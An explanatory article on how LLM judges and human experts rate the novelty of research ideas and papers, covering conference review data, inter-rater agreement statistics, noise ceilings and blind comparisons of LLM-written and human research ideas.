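# How LLM reviewers and human experts rate the novelty of research ideas and papers

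## What is a novelty rating, and how are two raters compared?

A novelty rating is a judgment, usually a number on a short scale, of how far a piece of research departs from what was already known. Scientists make such judgments when they review each other's papers and, less formally, when they choose which projects to pursue. Since 2024, researchers have also asked large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rate novelty, and have compared their ratings with those of human experts. An LLM that rated novelty well would be useful because submissions to large conferences have outgrown the supply of reviewers, and LLMs now produce research ideas faster than people can read them.

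### What experts mean by novelty

A contribution is usually considered novel to the extent that it differs from the existing literature. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) points out that this includes new combinations of known parts and known methods applied in new settings, as well as entirely new knowledge. Novelty and originality are hard to tell apart in practice, and most authors in the field, including Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2025) in *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper*, allow the two words to be used interchangeably. On Schopf and Färber's five-point scale, 1 means that every aspect of the idea already exists in prior work, 3 means that the idea combines or extends known approaches, and 5 means that it is absent from existing work and might open up new directions.

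Good research needs more than novelty. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tells its reviewers to consider originality separately from quality (whether the work is sound), clarity, and significance (whether anyone will build on it). Its 2026 guidelines give the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which can only separate two groups with a straight line, cannot reproduce a curved boundary. The result is rigorous, clear and important, but it isn't original because readers already know it.

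Suppose a student proposes to take a published method for catching citations that a language model made up and try it on Icelandic text. Nobody has done this, so the idea would count as new in a literature search. It is also feasible, since it would take only a few weeks. But almost anyone who read the original paper could have suggested it, so it scores low on non-obviousness, and its quality depends on how well the student carries it out. If the student instead proposed training the detector on librarians' eye movements as they check references, the idea would be much less obvious but also much less feasible.

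Some studies measure novelty and non-obviousness separately. *rTaste* (2026) assesses experiments that AI models proposed as follow-ups to published papers. To check novelty, two LLMs search the preprint server arXiv for earlier versions of the same experiment. An experiment counts as non-obvious if at least two of three reviewers estimate that "few or none" of ten researchers would have listed it. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) uses separate 0–3 scales for originality and non-obviousness, where a 0 for non-obviousness means "the standard next experiment any reader would propose".

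Ideas that seem more feasible can even seem less novel. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate machine-written hypotheses derived from their own papers, separately for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The more a hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, the more feasible and probable it seemed, and the less novel. A judge that gave more plausible hypotheses higher novelty scores would therefore tend to overrate the novelty of those closest to the scientist's own.

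An "idea" in this literature is a proposal for research that nobody has carried out yet, which raters judge from an abstract or a short plan. Sinhahajari and colleagues test only the research question, before a method is chosen, because rating a full idea involves guessing whether the method will work. Raters of a finished paper can also react to its results, experiments and writing.

### How a conference reviews a paper

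Many of the human ratings come from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, another large machine-learning conference. Three to five anonymous reviewers read each anonymous submission. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025), each reviewer writes a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors. The reviewer also scores soundness, presentation, contribution and their own confidence, and gives an overall rating. The possible overall ratings were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2024 and 2025, and 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in 2026.

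The authors then reply (the "rebuttal"), and reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews before the conference accepts or rejects each paper. Most accepted papers get a poster and a small number get a talk, or "oral". Some years have a middle tier, the "spotlight". Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* counts 5,120 posters and 223 orals.

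ICLR is especially useful because it publishes nearly all of this. Its rules keep the reviews of rejected papers online too, so researchers can compare an LLM with human reviewers on both rejected and accepted papers. The data do have some awkward features.

The ICLR review form no longer includes a novelty score. In 2022 and 2023, reviewers rated "Technical Novelty and Significance" and "Empirical Novelty and Significance". Schopf and Färber built their test from those ratings, but both fields combine novelty with importance. For other years, researchers have to extract remarks about novelty from the review text. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) gives examples from ICLR 2026. One reviewer praised "the first work I have seen" to attempt a certain constraint, and another dismissed a paper as "primarily procedural integration of existing components". When a human annotator checked the extracted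 remarks, some had nothing to do with novelty.

Reviewers see each other's scores during the discussion, and Kargaran and colleagues found that disagreement between them then shrinks by 9–10%. Scores from before the rebuttal are therefore closer to independent judgments. The official scores for 2026 are pre-rebuttal scores, because ICLR (2026) reset every score after somebody leaked reviewers' identities. That year's organizers also ran two detectors of machine-written text on all reviews and warned area chairs about those that both detectors marked as entirely LLM-generated. Some of the 2026 reviews treated as human were probably written by LLMs.

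### How researchers set up an LLM as a rater

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores or compares ideas for novelty. The researcher writes a prompt containing the idea, a definition of novelty, a rubric that explains each score, and instructions for formatting the answer. In *pointwise* judging, the model scores one item alone. *MLR-Bench* (2025), for instance, uses a 1–10 novelty scale for research proposals, where 1–2 means no new insights, 5–6 means some originality but similarities with existing approaches, and 9–10 means a groundbreaking concept. In *pairwise* judging, the model sees two items and picks the more novel one. Some formats fall between these two. For example, Sinhahajari and colleagues also show their judge six research questions at once and have it score each in light of the others.

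A judge also needs something to compare the idea with. With the simplest prompts, the model has only its memory. Schopf and Färber supply titles and abstracts of related work, about 25 per idea on average, taken from the papers that the idea's authors cited. This grounds the judgment in earlier work, but an idea will look more original than it is if its authors overlooked their closest predecessor. Sinhahajari and colleagues give the judge a few background papers and forbid it to use outside knowledge. Other setups, such as *rTaste*, let the model search.

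ICLR tells human reviewers to look up related work, but it doesn't require authors to compare their paper with anything published in the two months before the deadline, or with work that has appeared only as a preprint. Reviewers cannot reject a paper for leaving out such a comparison. An LLM that searches preprints and a reviewer who follows the rules could therefore reach different verdicts on the same paper without either making a mistake.

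An *LLM reviewer* performs a broader task. It receives a full paper, often with a conference's review form, and writes a whole review, usually with scores. The prompt doesn't have to mention novelty, and the review may or may not discuss it.

### Same order, same level, same attention

LLMs can differ from experts in how they rank work by novelty, how high they score it, and whether they address novelty at all when reviewing a paper.

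The difference between order and level is easiest to see with made-up numbers. An expert and two LLM judges score five papers for novelty on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Paper | Expert | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

Judge X agrees perfectly with the expert about which papers are more novel, and scores every one of them two points too high. Judge Y has exactly the expert's average and no idea which paper is which. Anyone who wanted to pick the best paper should use X. Anyone who compared only the averages would choose Y. The standard measures come out like this:

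| Measure | Judge X | Judge Y | Value for random scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| AUC | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 83% | 58% | 50% |
| Level bias | +2.0 | 0.0 | depends on the scores |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.0 | 2.4 | depends on the scores |

**Correlation** runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (perfect agreement). Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman, or rank, correlation does the same for the papers' ranks. Adding two points to every score changes neither correlation.

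**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same item as the human. Five papers make ten pairs, and Judge Y gets five right, as expected from random guessing. The 50% baseline assumes no ties. If the judge often gives both items the same score and the researchers count that as a miss, accuracy can fall below 50% even if the judge doesn't tend to disagree with the human. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), the model GPT-5.1 matched human choices about originality in 43 of 60 comparisons, ties excluded. That is about 72%, but sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 60% to 83%.

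**Balanced accuracy** and **AUC** (area under the curve) are for yes-or-no outcomes such as acceptance. Plain accuracy is misleading here. ICLR rejected 8,408 of the 13,763 papers it decided on in 2026, so a program that always answered "reject" would be right 61% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of accepted papers classified correctly and the percentage of rejected papers classified correctly. For this program, that is the average of 0% and 100%, or 50%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. In the table, the expert "accepts" the papers with a score of 6 or more, D and E. With the same cut-off, Judge X also accepts C, which lowers its balanced accuracy. Its AUC is still perfect because it scores D and E above the rest.

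**Level bias** is the judge's average score minus the expert's. The mean absolute difference is the average size of the gap between their scores, ignoring its sign. It can badly mislead on its own, because it is nearly the same for X, which ranks perfectly, and Y, which ranks at random. It is better to report it alongside a correlation, as *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) does when comparing LLM and expert novelty scores for 98 research ideas.

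A judge can also get the level wrong by giving scores with too little **spread**, which is usually expressed as a standard deviation. A third judge who gave the five papers 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 would match the expert's average, but with a standard deviation of 0.7 against the expert's 2.1. Scores bunched together like this can still have a low average error. On the 277 test ideas in Schopf and Färber's benchmark, a judge that answered 3 every time would miss by only 0.86 points on average, so an average error of about one point on a five-point scale is not evidence of skill. In a small early test by Wu and colleagues, ChatGPT gave the top novelty score both to papers that experts had rated high and to papers they had rated low, so its scores had no spread and gave no order to compare with the experts'.

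When raters sort work into categories, researchers often report **kappa**, which is agreement corrected for chance. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is affected both by how raters order the items and by how generous they are overall. In *rTaste*, Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 387 of 415 proposed experiments as distinct from existing work, GPT-6.1 Sol labeled only 298 as distinct, and their kappa was only 0.27. Random labeling in those proportions would produce 69% agreement, so a kappa of 0.27 corresponds to about 77% raw agreement, or about 94 disagreements. At least 89 of those were unavoidable because GPT-6.1 Sol called 89 fewer experiments distinct, so nearly all of the disagreement was about how different an experiment must be to count as distinct.

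Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. A correlation of 0.4 may therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much the experts agree.

None of these measures shows whether a model considers novelty unprompted, because the model has been told to rate it. To test this, researchers have to ask the model for a general review of a paper, then measure how often it raises novelty and how much novelty affects its verdict. A related test is whether the model notices the same things as human reviewers. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes "coverage", the share of human reviewers' remarks about novelty that closely match something in the model's text. Its prompt asks for an assessment of novelty, so coverage doesn't show whether the model would have raised novelty unprompted.

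Instead of novelty ratings, many comparisons of LLM and human reviewers use overall ratings or accept decisions, which are only loosely related to novelty. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers praise high-rated papers for novelty and sound methods, whereas their complaints about low-rated papers tend to concern writing, experiments and methodological flaws. An LLM could therefore predict overall ratings rather well by spotting weak experiments, yet be very bad at telling a new idea from an old one.

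## How far do human experts agree about novelty?

Two experts who review the same paper often give it quite different scores. They agree only a little more than chance would produce. Most of the evidence concerns overall quality, because conferences rarely ask for a novelty score, but agreement on novelty alone looks no higher in the few figures available.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS picked 10% of submissions at random and gave each one to two committees with different reviewers and area chairs. The committees didn't know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35%. The 882 include 118 papers that were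 withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27%.

Conferences reject most submissions, so two committees can agree on many rejections and still accept very different papers. In a NeurIPS experiment, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other had accepted. The same experiment in 2014 had a similar result. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers that year, and that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review process had been rerun.

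The committees agreed least about which papers to highlight. One set of committees picked 29 papers for a talk or a spotlight, the other set picked 25, and only 3 papers appeared on both lists, which is barely better than chance. Area chairs consider how many people a paper will interest when they choose highlights, so that choice may be more subjective than the decision to accept or reject.

The organizers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews for the papers with split decisions. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair sided with the other committee. Some splits occurred because one committee had found a flawed proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed.

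Developers of automated reviewers now use this experiment as a human baseline. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer predicted ICLR 2025 decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as when one NeurIPS committee's decisions are used to predict the other's. But the two figures come from different conferences with different acceptance rates, and neither measures novelty.

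### One reviewer against another

Single reviewers agree less than committees do, because a committee almost always pools at least three reviews. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.36 between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper at ICLR 2023. The correlation rose from 0.24 for reviewers with low confidence in their own judgment to 0.49 for those with the highest confidence, but only 10% of reviewers were that confident.

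For ICLR 2025, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.33. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers, and it can be read much like a correlation between two reviewers. For ICLR 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 across 112,180 pairs of reviewers. For ICLR 2027, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two.

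Although the correlations are low, reviewers' ratings are usually within one step of each other on the scale. *DeepInstructor* (2026) examines about 112,000 pairs of ICLR reviews. The two ratings were the same in 34% of pairs, 2 points (one step) apart in 46%, and 4 or more points apart in 20%. But most papers are near the acceptance threshold, where one step can change the decision. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that about 30% of ICLR 2026 decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by one step.

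Agreement at ICLR seems to have fallen as the conference has grown. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, fell from 0.56 in 2017 to 0.39 in 2020. Part of the more recent drop is probably due to timing, because the 2026 scores date from before the rebuttal, unlike those ICLR normally shows. But the 9–10% fall in disagreement that Kargaran and colleagues measured would raise a correlation of 0.18 only to about 0.21, assuming differences between papers stayed the same.

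Discussion may also make reviewers agree without making them more accurate. At NeurIPS 2021, the average scores of the two committees correlated at 0.58 before the authors replied and 0.59 at the end, so discussion within each committee barely increased its agreement with the other.

Agreement among reviewers is also low outside machine learning. A meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing, cited in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014), found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34.

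### Agreement about novelty itself

The most direct figure comes from scores that Si, Yang and Hashimoto collected for research ideas that had not been carried out. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, rated each idea's novelty from 1 to 10. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalyzes the scores for 98 of those ideas and finds an alpha of 0.24 to 0.26, depending on how it treats the distance between scores. Two experts gave the same score 19.6% of the time and differed by 1.8 points on average. Their overall scores were no more consistent. When Si, Yang and Hashimoto split the reviewers in two, the halves agreed on which ideas were good or bad 56.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

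For full papers, the evidence covers only rough substitutes for novelty ratings. In 2023 ACL, the main conference on natural language processing, replaced its overall rating with separate scores for soundness and "excitement". Its review form referred to novelty and excitement together as the "more subjective issue", but agreement was similar on both scores, with an alpha of about 0.3 for each. Reviewers gave the same soundness score considerably more often than the same excitement score, but alpha subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most papers get similar scores. At a 2023 computational neuroscience conference, Zahorodnii and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between reviewers' scores for the "impact" of short abstracts.

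Differing views of novelty may not fully explain why reviewers disagree in their overall ratings. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) reports low agreement (an alpha of 0.19) in first-round reviews at a journal that asks reviewers to judge validity only.

ICLR's novelty scores from 2022 and 2023 have a different problem, because reviewers who agree on a score may be agreeing about something other than novelty. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, took the 100 papers with the highest and the 100 with the lowest novelty scores among those on which reviewers closely agreed. A paper's group correctly predicted whether it was accepted 93.5% of the time for technical novelty and 97% of the time for empirical novelty. The link between novelty scores and acceptance would be weaker for papers with less extreme scores,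 but it makes the scores hard to interpret.

Liu and Zhai then ran an LLM-based system that rates a paper's novelty by comparing it with related work. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When they replaced the related work with that of a randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68, so the system can't have been basing its ratings on the comparison. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone, so the system and the reviewers apparently agreed about which papers were good rather than how novel they were.

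### The noise ceiling

We can calculate how closely any judge could match experts who agree this little. Suppose each reviewer's score has a total variance of 1 and is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every reviewer of that paper, and a private part, which is unrelated from one reviewer to the next. Only the shared part makes two reviewers' scores correlate, so if the correlation is 0.2, the shared part has a variance of 0.2 and the private part 0.8.

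Now imagine a perfect judge who reports the shared part exactly.

- **Against one reviewer.** The judge's scores and the reviewer's have a covariance of 0.2. Their standard deviations are √0.2 and 1. The correlation is therefore 0.2 / √0.2 = √0.2, or about 0.45. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*.
- **Against the average of three reviewers.** Averaging leaves the shared variance at 0.2 but cuts the private variance to 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. The shared part now makes up 0.2 / 0.47, or 43%, of the total. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of reviewers *k* and any correlation *r* between two of them: *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), here 0.6 / 1.4. The perfect judge's correlation with the average is the square root of 0.43, or about 0.65.

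A fourth human reviewer would do much worse than the perfect judge, because part of that reviewer's rating is also individual and not shared with the others. Their expected correlation with the average of the other three is 0.45 × 0.65, or about 0.29.

| Correlation between two reviewers | Perfect judge and one reviewer | Perfect judge and average of three | Another human and average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
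| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The model is crude but fits real data well. Given the intraclass correlation of 0.33 at ICLR 2025, it predicts a correlation of 0.44 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the others. Huang and Zhou measured 0.445. They estimate that a perfect judge's ratings would correlate at most 0.815 with the average reviewer rating, because each paper had about four reviewers.

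An LLM that correlates at 0.4 with the average of three reviewers could therefore outperform a typical human reviewer and still fall well short of the maximum possible correlation. Researchers sometimes mistake human-level agreement for that maximum. *Navigating Ideation Space* presents an automatic novelty score that correlates at 0.37 with the experts' average, and argues that this "approaches the practical upper bound" because pairs of experts agree no better. But the upper bound is higher than the agreement between two experts. With an alpha of 0.26, a perfect judge would correlate at about 0.64 with the average of two experts and 0.71 with the average of three.

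The ceiling also depends on which papers are in the sample, because reviewers agree more easily about a mix of terrible and brilliant papers than about borderline ones. Correlations from samples with different spreads of scores therefore aren't comparable. Huang and Zhou calculated a ceiling of 0.95 for 232 papers they chose to cover the whole range of scores. On that sample, GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, correlated at 0.42 with human ratings when it scored abstracts one at a time. On all 11,513 scored submissions, its correlation was 0.20.

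Noise in human scores doesn't explain every gap between LLMs and reviewers. A correlation of 0.1 with the average of three reviewers is poor even when the reviewers correlate at only 0.2 with each other. Noise also can't explain a large difference in average scores, because individual reviewers' errors cancel out over many papers. If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 400 papers has a standard error of only about 0.1, so an LLM that scores 2 points higher on average really is more generous than the reviewers.

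The calculation also treats reviewers' shared judgments as correct, so if they all undervalue a certain kind of paper, the "perfect" judge will undervalue it too.

### Do experts mark down novel work?

The main evidence for a shared bias against novelty comes from a grant competition at an American medical school. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 of the school's researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Each evaluator rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

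Boudreau and colleagues distinguished a proposal's novelty from its distance from the evaluator's expertise. A routine thyroid proposal, for example, is far from a heart specialist's expertise but isn't novel. The researchers measured distance by comparing the proposal's standard subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. They measured novelty as the share of the proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers.

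Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own work. The closest evaluators scored proposals about 1 point lower than the most distant ones, against an overall standard deviation of 2.6. Because evaluators were assigned at random, distance itself must have caused the difference. The researchers attribute it to specialists noticing more of a proposal's problems. They found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests. Evaluators were no harsher on proposals that were both close and novel than the separate effects of closeness and novelty would predict, and senior and junior evaluators behaved alike.

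Novelty had a larger estimated effect. Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.7 points (standard error 0.6). The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, slightly more novelty raised the score. Since distance raised scores and high novelty lowered them, unfamiliarity with the topic can't alone explain the penalty.

This second result is weaker because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The researchers controlled for topic, length, the author's publication record and other features, which limited the analysis to 689 scores. They acknowledge that very novel proposals might actually have less impact on average. The evaluators were rating impact, so they may have recognized a proposal's novelty and still scored it low because they thought the project would fail.

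If the penalty is a bias, adding reviewers won't remove it. Each proposal had about 14 evaluators, and averaging their scores cuts random variation to roughly a quarter of its original size but doesn't reduce a penalty they all apply.

Other studies suggest that reviewers like novelty. In Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that humans had rated as more novel. In the ICLR data, accepted papers also got higher novelty scores and more praise for novelty than rejected ones.

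These findings don't necessarily contradict the medical-school study. That study used keyword pairs to measure how unusual a proposal was, whether or not reviewers noticed. These findings rely on reviewers' judgments, and reviewers who like a paper for other reasons may also call it novel. It is plausible that experts reward the novelty they recognize and still mark down the proposals that depart furthest from the literature. But the evidence for this penalty comes mostly from one study in one field, and keyword pairs would miss a radical idea about a familiar subject.

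### Should disagreement be averaged away?

Zahorodnii and colleagues treat disagreement as noise. In their model, every paper has a true quality, and reviewers' scores vary around it, more widely for some reviewers than for others. They tested this on the neuroscience conference, where each abstract had about nine reviewers. Giving more weight to reviewers who had been close to the consensus on other abstracts reduced the average squared error from 0.055 to 0.046. But the "true" quality in this test was the average score of all the reviewers, so a reviewer who was right when everyone else was wrong would count as unreliable.

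Others think that much of the disagreement is legitimate. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes low agreement among grant reviewers mainly to the number of things they have to weigh, not to incompetence. ACL's organizers separated excitement from soundness partly because authors can argue about soundness but are unlikely to persuade reviewers that their taste in research is wrong. In the medical-school study, ranking proposals by the closest expert's score instead of the average score moved them by a mean of 32 places out of 150. The experts seemed to notice subtle differences among the best proposals, although the evidence for this is indirect.

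Whether to average reviewers' novelty scores depends on what the reviewers disagree about. Suppose three reviewers give an idea 4 out of 5 for novelty and a fourth gives it 1 because an earlier paper, which the others don't know, already did the same thing. The average of 3.25 suggests a moderately novel idea, but the correct score is 1. Averaging makes more sense if all four know the earlier paper and disagree only about how much the new idea adds to it.

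Most comparisons between LLMs and experts use the experts' average rating. An LLM that found an earlier paper with the same idea and gave the idea a 1 for novelty would score worse if the experts' average was higher.

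## Do experts find LLM-written ideas more novel than human ones?

Experts rated LLM-written ideas as more novel than human ones in the best-known blind comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). They scored short research proposals without being told who had written each one, and the LLM-written proposals scored 0.8 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. The advantage disappeared when other researchers carried out some of the proposals. In a separate study, experts looking for copied ideas traced about a quarter of LLM-written research documents to earlier papers.

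### A blind test with 104 researchers

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and 79 to review ideas. Twenty-four people did both, and nobody reviewed their own idea. All the ideas concerned prompting, the study of how to get better answers from an LLM by changing its instructions. Prompting projects need little computing power, so other researchers could carry them out later.

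The writers chose among seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual text, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. For every human idea, an LLM agent generated one on the same topic, so the reviewers' topic preferences couldn't favor the human or the LLM ideas. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. They received $300 each, and the five with the highest scores got another $1,000.

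The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. For each topic it retrieved up to 120 papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas and removed near-duplicates. It then ran a tournament in which the model repeatedly picked the better of two proposals. The winners made up the "AI ideas" condition. For a third condition, Chenglei Si picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand. Each condition had 49 ideas, and 17 ideas appeared in both AI conditions.

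Reviewers might have recognized LLM writing, so every proposal followed the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan, and an LLM rewrote them all in one style. Si checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. Length may still have been a clue, because the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902.

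Each idea received two to four reviews, for a total of 298. Reviewers spent about half an hour on each review and gave five scores from 1 to 10:

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

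The gap of 0.8 is moderate, since individual novelty scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8. If we drew one review of an AI idea and one of a human idea at random, the AI idea would have the higher novelty score roughly 62% of the time, with ties split evenly.

Si and colleagues tested the gap in three ways:

- **By review.** They treated every review as a separate data point. This overstates the amount of evidence, because reviews of the same idea aren't independent.
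- **By idea.** They averaged the reviews of each idea and compared 49 ideas with 49 others. The averages were 4.86 for human ideas and 5.62 for AI ideas (p = 0.03).
- **By reviewer.** They calculated how much higher each reviewer scored AI ideas than human ones. The average difference among 70 reviewers was 0.94. Harsh and lenient reviewers can't distort this comparison, because each reviewer serves as their own baseline.

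The novelty gap was statistically significant in all three tests for both AI conditions. The ideas that the agent chose itself scored significantly higher than human ideas on excitement in two tests, but their feasibility, effectiveness and overall scores didn't differ significantly in any test. The ideas that Si picked also had a significantly higher overall score in two of the three tests.

The difference in feasibility wasn't significant, but in the comparison by idea, the data fit anything from AI ideas being about 0.8 points less feasible than human ones to their being 0.3 points more feasible. Reviewers complained that AI proposals were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or left out obvious baselines (the existing methods a new one should beat). One proposal involved further training a model with 176 billion parameters, which requires a lot of expensive hardware.

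These weaknesses had little influence on the overall scores, which correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. Reviewers usually liked ideas they found new, even if the ideas were hard to carry out.

### Was it a fair contest?

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study. On average, the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on before, which is close to typical. Reviewers also noticed that human ideas stayed close to existing work and common datasets, and that some writers seemed to prefer workable plans over surprising ones.

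The agent, meanwhile, submitted the top-ranked ideas from a pool of thousands. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore describes the study as a comparison of two processes for generating and selecting ideas. It recommends that such studies report how many ideas each side produced and how each side chose which to submit.

Selection may have contributed little to the novelty gap, though. The agent's ranking method was hardly better than chance at predicting which of these ideas the reviewers would like, and Si's own selection raised the average novelty score by only 0.17 points. Ordinary ideas from the agent might therefore have scored nearly as high. The objection about the human ideas is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how the writers' best ideas would have scored.

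The reviewers also couldn't see how repetitive the agent was, because each read only about four proposals. By an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, and the share of new ideas kept falling as it wrote more. This repetition couldn't lower the novelty scores, but it matters to someone who wants a steady supply of new ideas.

The reviewers' low agreement, described in the previous section, is a smaller problem here because this comparison uses average ratings. But it does make it hard to tell which particular AI ideas were novel.

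### How LLM judges scored the same ideas

Si and colleagues also used their reviews to test LLM judges. They took the quarter of the ideas with the highest average review scores and the quarter with the lowest. They counted any score above a judge's own median as a prediction that the idea belonged to the top group. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, getting 53.3% right when it compared ideas in pairs and 51.7% when it scored them one at a time. GPT-4o got 45.0% right in pairs and 50.0% one at a time. The lowest result, 43.3%, came from the reviewer module of the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers and reviews them.

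The test probably involved only about 60 ideas, since all five percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60. With 60 ideas, random guessing would usually score between 37% and 63%. The test was therefore too small to show which judge was best or whether any was worse than chance, but the results make it unlikely that any of these models could predict the reviewers' opinions well.

Claude had done much better on published work. When Si and colleagues rewrote ICLR 2024 submissions as proposals and paired accepted papers with rejected ones, Claude picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. Finished papers are easier to tell apart because their authors have already dropped or repaired what didn't work. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or decisions in training, because ICLR had published them before the model came out. Its accuracy on conference decisions was therefore a poor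 guide to its accuracy on new ideas.

The test was about the general quality of the ideas, and these models are now more than two years old, so it can't show how well current models judge novelty.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas held up when researchers carried them out. Each of 43 researchers carried out one idea from the first study, and 19 of these ideas were written by humans and 24 by AI. Participants named their preferred topics, and the organizers assigned each a random idea from those topics without revealing its source. If participants had chosen which idea to carry out, they might have taken only the promising ones, or the strongest researchers might have preferred either the human or the AI ideas.

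Participants had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They submitted their code and a paper of at least four pages. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset or the number of test examples, but not the proposed method. Both groups made about three changes per project. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | Human idea: before | after | change | AI idea: before | after | change |
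|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be lower the second time, is an unlikely explanation because the organizers didn't select ideas for their high scores. Beforehand, the AI ideas in this study had about the same novelty scores as all the AI ideas in the first study.

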